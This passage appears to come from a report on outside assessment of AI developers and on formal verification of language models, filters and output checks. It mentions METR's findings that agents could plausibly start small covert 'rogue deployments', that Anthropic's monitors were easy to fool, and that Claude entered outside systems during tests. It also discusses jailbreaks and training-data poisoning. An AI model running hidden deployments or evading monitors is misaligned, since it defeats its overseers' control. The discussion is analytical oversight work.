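Assessors' own writing is the best evidence of what this approach can deliver. In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report*, a long report on the risks from its own models. One part covers misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The case there rests on separate claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment went unnoticed. The company concluded that the risk was low.

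In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's best guess that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This kind of reassurance stops holding as models become more capable, even if the safeguards keep working.

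They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, the agreement is much weaker evidence that the risk is low. In an invented example, an investigation reports "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 60% of the time when it is high. Someone who initially thought the two equally likely should be only about 61% confident that the risk is low after reading a "low risk" report. If the investigation were equally likely to report "low risk" in both cases, the report shouldn't change their confidence at all.

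The last reason came from unpublished material. Anthropic's internal version of the report contained examples that the company left out of the published one, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they worked only from the internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They had not yet been given wider access and could not test the monitoring themselves.

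A second review shows how much a private document can add. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the central estimate was just under two and the company thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from Anthropic's numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was defensible, but "about two" would have been more informative.

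The difference mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this risk. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold. An outsider with only Anthropic's published report would have had much less reason to suspect that they had.

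METR used similarly limited wording in its first report on several companies, published in May. It found that AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. These findings are more specific than "our models are safe" because they are tied to a period, a kind of harm and the conditions under which a company could stop it.

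### What a league table certifies

An assessor can also publish a table of scores for many models. In a hypothetical example, an assessor runs AI agents through 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat. The best model cheats in 1% of runs and the worst in 60%.

A difference this large gives a buyer whose work resembles the scenarios good reason to prefer the first model to the second.

But the best model could cheat more than 1% of the time when working for a customer, because the assessor chose the scenarios instead of drawing them at random from the tasks people give to agents. An average can also hide a fault concentrated in one scenario. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 25% of runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 1%. For a customer whose work resembled that scenario, the relevant figure would be 25%.

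Public scores may also become less informative as developers respond to them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that when companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. We also can't use a table of cheating rates to judge whether the housing assistant gives a misleading answer about a carpet, because cheating on a task and misleading a tenant are different faults.

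### Who pays the assessor, and who can dismiss them

An assessor who depends on a developer for income has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, since the companies they audit pay them. The traditional answer is that an audit firm's reputation is worth more to it than any one client. Arthur Andersen's collapse after the Enron scandal supports this, but it also shows that the penalty can come after investors have lost their money. There is also no penalty unless someone discovers the failure. Enron's bankruptcy exposed its auditor, but thousands of tenants could lose part of their deposits without anyone connecting the losses to an assessor's careless opinion about a chatbot.

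Desai describes a subtler conflict of interest, in which a firm assesses safety controls that it helped a company design. A narrow assessment can do as much damage, because customers may take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system even if the assessment left out the serious risks. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start and to have their work independently reviewed.

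Some of this can be avoided by choosing assessors who don't need the developer's money. Anthropic has adopted the rule that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR is a nonprofit that relies on donors. But assessors can have other ties to developers. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, and quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards that bind accountants.

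Moving assessors into the developer's offices may make this worse. Chiodo expects them to go to staff drinks on Fridays and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that the arrangement was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the assessors, or having colleagues who stay outside check their conclusions, might help protect their independence while keeping the access that makes them well informed.

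METR's published work is some evidence against capture. Within three weeks, it called one part of Anthropic's risk report far from adequate and suggested that the company had plausibly crossed a warning threshold without saying so. A captured assessor probably would not have published either criticism. But this does not answer Gyges's other complaint, that METR lacks power over Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. The comparison is weak, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor. A law that gives assessors a right of access, as the one in Illinois is meant to do, would meet this objection better than relying on the company's goodwill.

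### Evidence that the public cannot read

The terms of METR's work have changed quickly. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could veto its publication and redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can no longer veto METR's conclusions under the arrangement announced in October. It can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

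For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The assessors were free to publish their main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have the conclusions without most of the grounds for them. Much of the redacted evidence was also open to more than one interpretation, so another competent assessor might have read it differently.

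Chiodo thinks a developer that reserves the right to redact findings has already lost the argument about safety. Amodei has promised that Anthropic will not redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. The public cannot tell from a redacted page why the text was removed.

METR partly makes up for the redactions by disclosing them. It had the right to say whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can at least see how much they are taking on trust.

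Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an OpenAI agent's attack on the company Hugging Face, wants assessors to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other developers could then copy safety practices that work, and scientists who do not profit from AI could form their own views. It would also be easier to tell good assessors from bad ones. Cotra argues that outsiders can hardly judge the quality of an investigation if the assessor shares only a verdict. METR itself described its methods in the Hugging Face case but withheld its prompts and code.

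Some evidence is safer to publish than other evidence. Publishing how a company monitors its agents may help its rivals become safer, but publishing how it doubled the speed of its research would help them go faster, which many supporters of outside assessment are trying to prevent. This conflict would be mild for the housing assistant, because the service could publish its test questions after use, the lawyers' instructions and the lawyers' disagreements without revealing anything about how the developer trains its models.

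### Who counts as an auditor

Outside California's new register, anyone can call themselves an AI auditor, and a poorly chosen one can do harm as well as produce a worthless report. All four incidents in which Claude entered other organisations' systems happened in tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet, according to Anthropic. An assessor with deep access also becomes a target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and in May others tried and failed to reach its internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both events as near-misses and spent more on security.

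The established way to deal with this in other industries is accreditation, in which a recognised body checks an assessor's competence and impartiality. Desai recommends it where appropriate, and describes a new service that combines an accountants' examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter. Combining the two skills is sensible because an accountant may know how to trace whether a company followed its complaints procedure but not how to get round a model's safeguards, while the reverse may be true of a security researcher.

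An accreditor needs standards to judge assessors against, however, and few exist yet for frontier AI. California has only begun to convene the groups that will write its standards. If the rules reward paperwork, they could favour large assurance firms over small research groups that are better at finding dangerous behaviour. Finding qualified assessors for the housing service is easier because the relevant professions already exist. A developer can ask for a qualified housing lawyer and a statistician without waiting for anyone to define an AI auditor.

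### Methods that lag behind the models

An accountant checks a company's accounts against rules that the profession has spent decades refining, but Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Such an audit is also hard to staff. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because nobody else can check that role's work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to construct tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

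Cotra goes further and doubts that there is much to audit yet. An assessor can only verify a claim that is precise enough to be false, and most of what companies publish about the risk of losing control of AI is too vague for that. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would have outsiders spend less time checking companies' claims and more time forming their own hypotheses about what could go wrong and finding ways to test them.

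This weakens the comparison with financial audit but not the case for letting outsiders in, because an investigation can be useful long before anyone can issue a certificate. METR's researcher had no professional standard for attacking Anthropic's monitors, but still learned that they were easy to fool and what would make them harder to fool. Ziosi and colleagues similarly value California's law because it generates evidence for later rules. They also say that the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

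Evaluation methods are least developed for the most serious and least familiar risks, but an assessor of the housing assistant could start with methods that already work: a random sample of tenants' questions, pairs of enquiries that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity, the complaints file, and an interview with whoever decides which complaints to act on. These would be enough to reveal, for example, that the developer had received forty letters about worn carpets and answered none of them.

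## What has been proved about language models and their filters

An assessor with the housing assistant's weights could try to prove something about the network itself instead of sampling its replies. Hatfield-Dodds argued that current tools cannot usefully verify even a small language model, and Ammann largely agreed. But researchers have proved some things about language models and their filters, and these results show how much a seller could already prove.

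### How a verifier follows a range of inputs

A test runs a network on one input, while a verifier starts with a range for every input number and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain every possible result. If an image classifier's score for "cat" stays above its score for every other label, the verifier has proved that the classifier answers "cat" for every input in the starting ranges.

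The calculated ranges are often wider than the true ones. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, give a small example. Let *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and suppose one layer computes

*y*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> and *y*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>.

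Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the simplest method gives a range from −4 to 4. But *y*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub> is 2*x*<sub>1</sub>, which also lies between −2 and 2. The method's range is too wide because it doesn't account for the inputs that the two results share. For example, when *y*<sub>1</sub> is 2, *y*<sub>2</sub> has to be 0.

These errors multiply with depth. If the second layer also computes *y*<sub>1</sub> − *y*<sub>2</sub>, ten such pairs of layers in a row give ranges 1,024 times too wide. A range that is too wide never produces a false certificate, but it may include forbidden values that the network never reaches, and then the verifier's result is inconclusive.

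Better methods express each range as a formula in the original inputs, and they give the exact answer for this example. They still lose precision when a range includes both negative and positive numbers and a unit turns the negative ones into zero but passes the positive ones through. A verifier can split the range at zero and treat the two pieces separately, but in the worst case the number of pieces doubles with every unit.

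### Small changes to text

Researchers most often verify that small changes to an input leave a classifier's answer the same. A small change is easy to define for a photograph. For example, each pixel's brightness may move by one step out of 255, which nobody would notice. This gives each pixel a range of values that a verifier can use.

Text has no such range. Adding "not" to "Landlords may keep the deposit" reverses its meaning, while "Owners can hold on to the security money" means much the same as the original but shares hardly a word with it. Because there are far too many texts to check one at a time, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a practical proof needs a set of texts with a compact description, such as all those that fit a pattern.

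Many researchers instead work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, because a verifier can put a range around a number. But most points in such a range correspond to no word. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used ranges that reached only 3–7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the original was the only real text in each range.

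### How large the verified networks are

Developers of verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. In 2026, the winning program settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in the other 1,182 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The table shows three of the network types in the competition, including the largest.

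| Network | Parameters | What the verifier had to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | About 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence all get the same label |
| Two image classifiers built as transformers, the design behind language models | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes in brightness leave the label the same |
| Largest image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them leave the label the same |

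The designers of the transformer problems made those networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify. The sentence classifier is small because a separate language model first turns each sentence into numbers, and the proof does not cover that model. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, reports that new language models have up to hundreds of billions of parameters. That is more than a thousand times the size of the largest network in the competition, and millions of times the size of the two transformers.

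Zhang and colleagues went further with a real language model, GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. For 45 of 50 prompts, they certified that small disturbances to the embeddings would not make any of the 19 next most likely tokens more likely than the model's top choice. When they included the whole vocabulary, they could certify this for only 20 of the 50. These results are weaker than a proof because they rely on an error estimate, which was obtained from samples and doubled for safety. On a version of GPT-2 about three times as large, certifying the behaviour of one layer took about 45 minutes per sample.

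A customer also has to trust the verifier. In the competition, the program that came fourth gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while the winner gave one. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually produce proofs that other software can check, as verifiers for ordinary software already do.

### A toxicity filter

If a whole model is too large to verify, a service could try to verify part of it. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, examined filters that decide whether a prompt is toxic, and verified only the last layer. By that point the filter has turned the prompt into a list of numbers *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*d*</sub>. The last layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

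*f*(*x*) = σ(*w*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*x*<sub>*d*</sub> + *b*).

Here σ is a strictly increasing function, and the filter flags a prompt if the score exceeds a threshold τ. Kezins and colleagues ran 10,000 known toxic prompts through each filter, recorded the resulting lists of numbers and drew a box around them, with lower limit *l*<sub>*i*</sub> and upper limit *u*<sub>*i*</sub> in each direction.

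The lowest score in the box must be at one corner. To find it, take the lower limit wherever the weight is positive and the upper limit wherever it is negative:

*z*<sub>min</sub> = Σ min(*w*<sub>*i*</sub>*l*<sub>*i*</sub>, *w*<sub>*i*</sub>*u*<sub>*i*</sub>) + *b*.

If σ(*z*<sub>min</sub>) is above τ, the filter flags every point in the box. The test is exact and takes one pass through the list, even for a filter with eight billion parameters.

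All three filters failed the test, both with a single box and with several smaller boxes around clusters of examples. The failing corner need not correspond to any real prompt, and Kezins and colleagues had no way to turn it back into words. However, they found that each filter missed some of the original 10,000 prompts, with scores as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the thresholds. A single box around all 10,000 examples was therefore bound to fail, and in those cases the proof adds little to running the filter on the examples.

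They also tried a less strict method, which fits bell curves to the examples and calculates how much of the fitted distribution lies above the threshold. The table compares the results with an ordinary test on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts, using the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of mistake.

| Filter built on | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts wrongly flagged | Box test | Share of fitted distribution above the threshold |
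|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 | 25 | Failed | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 3 | Failed | 80% |
| BERT | 86 | 6 | Failed | 55% |

The filter that did worst in the ordinary test has the highest certified share, and the one that caught every toxic prompt comes second. The percentages describe the fitted curves, not the share of toxic prompts that a filter will stop. A lower threshold raises BERT's certified share to 100%, but the filter then flags 59 of the 100 harmless prompts.

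"Harm" in these proofs means similarity to the 10,000 chosen examples, which come from a collection of machine-generated hate speech. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates cover no other kind of harm, such as encouragement of self-harm or violations of privacy. Coverage was poor even for new examples of hate speech. For the Llama filter, a box drawn around 9,900 examples contained only 23 of 100 new ones, so passing the test would have proved nothing about the other 77.

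The proofs cover inputs that are lists of numbers, and no proof connects those lists to the texts that users type. Even a filter that passed verification would not be enough to make an assistant ethical, because it would probably miss a landlord's request for an advertisement that subtly discourages families with children.

### A limit on going off topic

In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) proved a result about complete replies that holds for every possible prompt. They wanted to stop people from using a specialised assistant for other purposes, such as getting a health chatbot to help with tax fraud.

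Their system has two models. The main model *L* writes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*. A much smaller guide model *G*, which has seen only on-topic text, then calculates how likely it would be to write the same reply. The guide never sees the prompt. If the reply is *N* tokens long, the software accepts it only if

*L*(*y* | *x*) ≤ 2<sup>*kN*</sup> *G*(*y*),

where a smaller *k* makes the test stricter. After a rejection the main model tries again, up to *T* times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

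The guarantee follows in three steps:

1. On any one try, the system returns *y* only if the main model writes it, which has probability *L*(*y* | *x*).
2. If *y* fails the test, the system never returns it. If *y* passes, *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup> *G*(*y*). Either way, the probability of returning *y* on that try is at most 2<sup>*kN*</sup> *G*(*y*).
3. Over *T* tries, the probability is at most *T* times as large, so

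P(system returns *y* | *x*) ≤ *T* · 2<sup>*kN*</sup> · *G*(*y*).

The limit does not depend on the prompt. A jailbreak can make the main model more likely to write a forbidden reply, but the software rejects the reply if its probability exceeds the limit.

Suppose the housing assistant uses this system with *k* = 5 and one try, and a user asks for a soup recipe. If the guide gives each of the recipe's 20 tokens a probability of 0.005, the bound on the assistant's probability of giving that recipe is (32 × 0.005)<sup>20</sup>, or about 10<sup>−16</sup>. For a reply about deposits, the guide might give each token a probability of 0.05. The bound is then above 1, so it doesn't limit how often the assistant gives that reply.

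Emde and colleagues tested the method on medical questions, using a main model with eight billion parameters and a guide with 184 million. When they set *k* so that the system rejected 10% of good medical answers, the bound was below 10<sup>−10</sup> for 95% of the off-topic replies in their test set. To keep the bound below 10<sup>−5</sup> for every off-topic reply in the set, the system had to reject about 15% of good answers when allowed a single try. On a medical benchmark, the score fell from 73.4% without the certificate to 66.7% with the bound at 10<sup>−5</sup> and 47.7% with it at 10<sup>−10</sup>.

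Each bound applies to one exact reply. Limiting the chance that the assistant goes off topic at all would require adding up the bounds for every off-topic reply, which Emde and colleagues say is intractable. If there were a million off-topic replies with a bound of 10<sup>−5</sup> each, the assistant could go off topic every time without exceeding any single bound. The certificate also covers only the off-topic replies that somebody has collected, such as answers about geography.

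Staying on topic is easier to certify than being ethical because word choice reveals a text's topic. A small model can learn which words belong to housing advice without capturing what the advice means. "Landlords may refuse tenants with children" and "Landlords may not refuse tenants with children" are equally on topic. Emde and colleagues admit that their guide may not distinguish sentences that look alike but have opposite meanings. They describe the method as "shushing" a model rather than aligning it.

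The guide also rates each reply without its context. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns but, as they point out, a bad one to a question about how often to shower. The carpet reply would pass easily because "Landlords may deduct the cost of damage" is typical housing advice. To certify ethical behaviour in the same way, the developer would need a guide that gave every unethical reply a low probability, and building one would require solving the original problem first.

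### Swapping gendered words

Fairness certificates are closer to what most people would call ethical. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to read a sentence describing a person in the 1994 US census data and predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They wanted to prove that replacing "male" with "female", or any gendered word with another, would not change the prediction.

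The researchers made the proof easier by first training the embeddings so that gendered words had almost the same numbers. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and of "female" as the gendered words, and found that the largest distance among them was 0.0003. For each sentence, they then searched for the widest range around the embeddings in which the verifier could prove that the prediction stayed the same. If that range extended at least 0.0003 in every direction, they certified the sentence, because one proof then covered every combination of swaps between gendered words.

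The method produced certificates for 45 of 50 sentences on a model with eight transformer blocks (groups of layers), but for only 6 on a model with ten, although both models were right 88% of the time on test data. The method cannot distinguish whether the larger model is less fair or its ranges became too loose for a proof. Chen and colleagues left out BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, because verifying it was intractable.

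The certificate covers only a yes-or-no prediction, for particular sentences and a particular group of words. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models can also learn bias from other facts correlated with gender, which the certificate does not cover. For example, an assistant could pass every test of swapped words by giving the same advice about "Mr Lee" and "Ms Lee", but still tell landlords to avoid anyone who works part-time, which would exclude more women than men in many places.

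Chen and colleagues also certified a toxicity filter, which kept its verdict for half of 50 sentences when they allowed for swaps between similar toxic words. Their examples of toxic terms include "gay". The proof takes the word list as given, so a filter that reliably censored that word would do well on such a certificate, even though many people would consider it unfair.

### Tampered training data

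*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) certifies that an attacker who alters a limited number of training examples cannot make a system produce a chosen harmful phrase. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on every token, so an altered example can change only one model's vote. Suppose 60 models vote for "two" months' rent and 30 vote for "three". An attacker who alters 14 examples can shift the vote to 46 against 44 at most, so the assistant still writes "two".

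In Ghitu and Wicker's experiments, some certificates for an assistant's calls to other software held even if an attacker had modified 0.5% of the data. Running so many models for every reply is slow, which they call an open problem. The property is also narrow, because someone has to name the harmful phrase in advance. If the original training data gave the wrong deposit cap, the models could unanimously vote for the wrong answer without any attack.

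### Proofs from a model's internal mechanisms

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network computes its answers. A good explanation can shorten a proof about the network, because the verifier no longer has to treat it as a set of unstructured numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used such explanations to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of one-layer transformers that picked the largest of several numbers. Better explanations gave shorter proofs and tighter bounds, but small errors with no apparent structure added up and weakened the results. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that work of this kind is still limited to small models.

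A proof can also correct an explanation of how a model works. Earlier researchers had identified two components of GPT-2, called attention heads, that seemed to detect repeated names. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 prompts. For one head, they proved on all 60 that the smallest disturbances they tried would not change which token it weighted most. For the other, they could prove this on only one prompt. An assessor who looked only at the undisturbed prompts could easily have judged the two heads equally dependable.

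In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied how a model the size of GPT-2 chooses a single or double closing quotation mark to match the opening one. Somani proved that the mechanism for this task chooses correctly on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed set, and that small disturbances just before the output do not change its choice. The full set of checks took 67 seconds.

However, Somani verified a modified mechanism, not the one the model had learned. Somani removed a type of calculation that is hard to verify, replaced some attention heads with short programs and retrained the parts that read the programs' results. Small mechanisms extracted from the trained network had repeatedly come close to perfect accuracy on new prompts without reaching it. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact version needed all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that researchers must build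 a mechanism they can verify.

The proof allows only two possible answers, so it does not show that the model would write a quotation mark at all if it could choose any token. The deposit cap is a comparable task, with one right answer that depends on a few facts in the prompt. To prove something about it, a developer would probably have to rebuild part of the assistant, as Somani did. Proving the separate deposit calculator correct would be simpler.

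## Checking each output against written rules

A seller who cannot prove anything useful about a whole network can instead check each reply against written rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks that does this. A customer sends a question and a reply to an API, and the service reports whether the reply follows from a set of logical rules. AWS advertises both "mathematically rigorous guarantees" and "up to 99% accuracy". The service can still make errors because only one step of the process is a proof.

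### From a document to a verdict

The customer starts by uploading a document, which for the housing developer might be a guide to the law on deposits. AWS's technical paper on the product, by An, Bayless and colleagues, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describes what happens next:

1. Software splits the document into passages. A language model finds the rules in each passage and writes them as variables and logical formulas, which the customer can test and correct.
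2. When the assistant answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and the reply into those variables. Each translation has premises, which are the facts of the case, and claims, which are what the reply asserts about them.
3. The software compares the three translations. By default, all three must support a claim before the service will rule on it.
4. A solver, a program that looks for values that make a set of formulas true, tests the claim against the rules and the premises.
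5. The service returns a verdict and the rules behind it.

The rule for the deposit cap might be

*depositIsLawful* if and only if *deposit* ≤ 2 × *monthlyRent*.

Suppose a tenant who pays £900 a month asks about a deposit of £2,000, and the assistant replies that it is lawful. The solver looks for a situation in which the rule, the two amounts and the claim are all true. It finds none, because £2,000 is over the £1,800 limit, so it returns INVALID. The solver returns VALID only if it can show that the claim cannot be false while the rules and premises are true.

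AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* lists seven verdicts. The housing examples in the table are invented.

| Verdict | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim must be true | Rent £900, deposit £1,500: "That is lawful" |
| INVALID | The claim must be false | Rent £900, deposit £2,000: "That is lawful" |
| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false | Deposit £1,500, rent not stated: "That is lawful" |
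| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises contradict each other or the rules | The tenant gives two different rents |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translators disagree | One counts a pet bond as part of the deposit and another doesn't |
| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the logic is too much to process | A reply that works through a very long lease |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text matches no variable | A remark about carpets, when the rules mention only deposits |

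If a reply contains several claims, the worst verdict becomes the overall result. But AWS's ranking of verdicts leaves out NO_TRANSLATIONS, so a reply can be VALID overall even when the service has checked only part of it. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to hand in homework late because of a fake doctor's note. The claim may pass if no variable records whether a note is fake.

AWS also states in its documentation that the service works only in US English, doesn't detect off-topic replies, and doesn't protect against injection attacks. It adds that the checks never block anything. The developer's own software has to handle each verdict, so a developer could truthfully advertise that it checks every reply and still send tenants the ones that fail.

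### What the solver adds

The solver is valuable when several rules interact. An and colleagues describe a park with a low-season price, a discount for seniors, a tax, and credit that visitors can buy at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can get in during the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. She would pay $35.75 with the normal senior discount, but buying $15 of credit lowers the total to about $35.34, even though using credit reduces her discount. The solver found this case and returned SATISFIABLE. Two older Claude models judged the chatbot's answer correct and gave plausible but wrong reasons.

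The AWS service also returns enough detail for someone else to repeat the logical step with a different theorem prover. A validation service could then recheck the logic without trusting AWS, but it would still have to check that the formulas mean the same thing as the English.

### Where the proof begins and ends

AWS warns in its documentation that the translation of questions and replies "may contain errors" and describes only the solver's step as "mathematically sound". A VALID result therefore guarantees that a claim follows from the policy only if the rules express the policy correctly and the translation of the conversation is accurate.

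The rules can be wrong before any output is checked. AWS's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with Automated Reasoning checks* calls their creation "probabilistic in nature" and urges customers to edit the results. An and colleagues tried automatic translation on Ryanair's refund policy. Near the beginning, the policy rules out refunds for passengers who miss a flight that operated, but later it makes exceptions, including one for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The translation treated the first rule as absolute, so when a chatbot correctly told a passenger who had been refused boarding that a refund was due, the check labeled the answer IMPOSSIBLE.

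Some problems were in the policy itself. It offers a possible refund after a five-hour delay but does not make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight can claim one. In an earlier version of *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) observe that only people with authority over a policy can settle what it was meant to say. Correcting the rules for this one policy took several hours. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and a reviewer would struggle to check how they all interact.

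Using three translators catches many slips in reading the replies, but not a mistake that all three make. Suppose a tenant pays £225 a week, and every translator multiplies by four to get a monthly rent of £900. The correct figure is £975, because a year has 52 weeks, not 48. If the assistant tells her that a £1,900 deposit is above the cap, the proof is correct for a rent of £900 and the verdict is VALID, but the answer is wrong because the true cap is £1,950. AWS advises customers to design rules that don't require the translators to calculate anything.

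*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) reports a manual audit of 50 such translations, all of them reasoning steps that had passed a solver. Forty-six were faithful to the original, three made a stronger claim than the original, and one changed the meaning in a way that could have produced a misleading pass. A second language model may be a poor check on the first. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), judges built on Mistral and Phi models accepted more than 96% of correct translations on one benchmark, but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the wrong ones.

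The newest models translate much better, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on translating mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. An automatic judge rejected 11.0% and 12.8% of their translations, respectively, but a review put real translation errors at no more than 1.8% of the total for either model. Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of that review, including for its own translations.

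*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) points out that policies are harder to translate into logic than theorems because they leave more unsaid. Its method produces several formal versions of one requirement and flags any that are not equivalent. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) tests a related method on Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, and a solver compares the two logical versions. A mismatch shows that the meaning changed, and a match is encouraging, though the same misreading could survive all three translations. A survey, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), still calls checking the meaning "an open challenge". These methods would be most useful to the housing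 developer for finding questions to ask a lawyer.

### What the 99% measures

Most people who read AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) would assume that about 99 verdicts in 100 are right. The technical paper reports a different measure, which An and colleagues call soundness:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all answers tested).

Their test used ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents with human-written answers. They made some of the answers wrong, for instance by removing a condition or changing a yes to a no. The final set had 377 correct answers and 186 that the service should not approve. They ran each one three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using rules that nobody had corrected by hand. The table compares the results with those of other methods and with a hypothetical checker, added in the last row.

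| Method | Wrong answers approved, of 558 | Correct answers approved, of 1,131 | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, all three translators must agree | 10 | 169 | 99.4% |
| AWS, no repeated translation | 27 | 317 | 98.4% |
| Three language-model judges, all must agree | 30 | 366 | 98.2% |
| LINC, an earlier research system | 1 | 75 | 99.9% |
| A checker that approves nothing (hypothetical) | 0 | 0 | 100% |

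AWS's service let through a third as many wrong answers as the panel of judges, but it left 85% of the correct answers (962) unconfirmed. If we count those as mistakes, only 42% of its decisions were right. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a checker for withholding approval, and they also report the share of correct answers approved. Their "soundness" is weaker than the property Amer and colleagues describe, because a guard with that property would have blocked all ten of the wrong answers that AWS's service let through.

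In this test the service marked 179 answers VALID, and ten of them were wrong, or about one in 18. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) states that more than 99% of VALID flags on this dataset were correct, but the paper's figure is 94.4%. The earlier version reported 92.6%.

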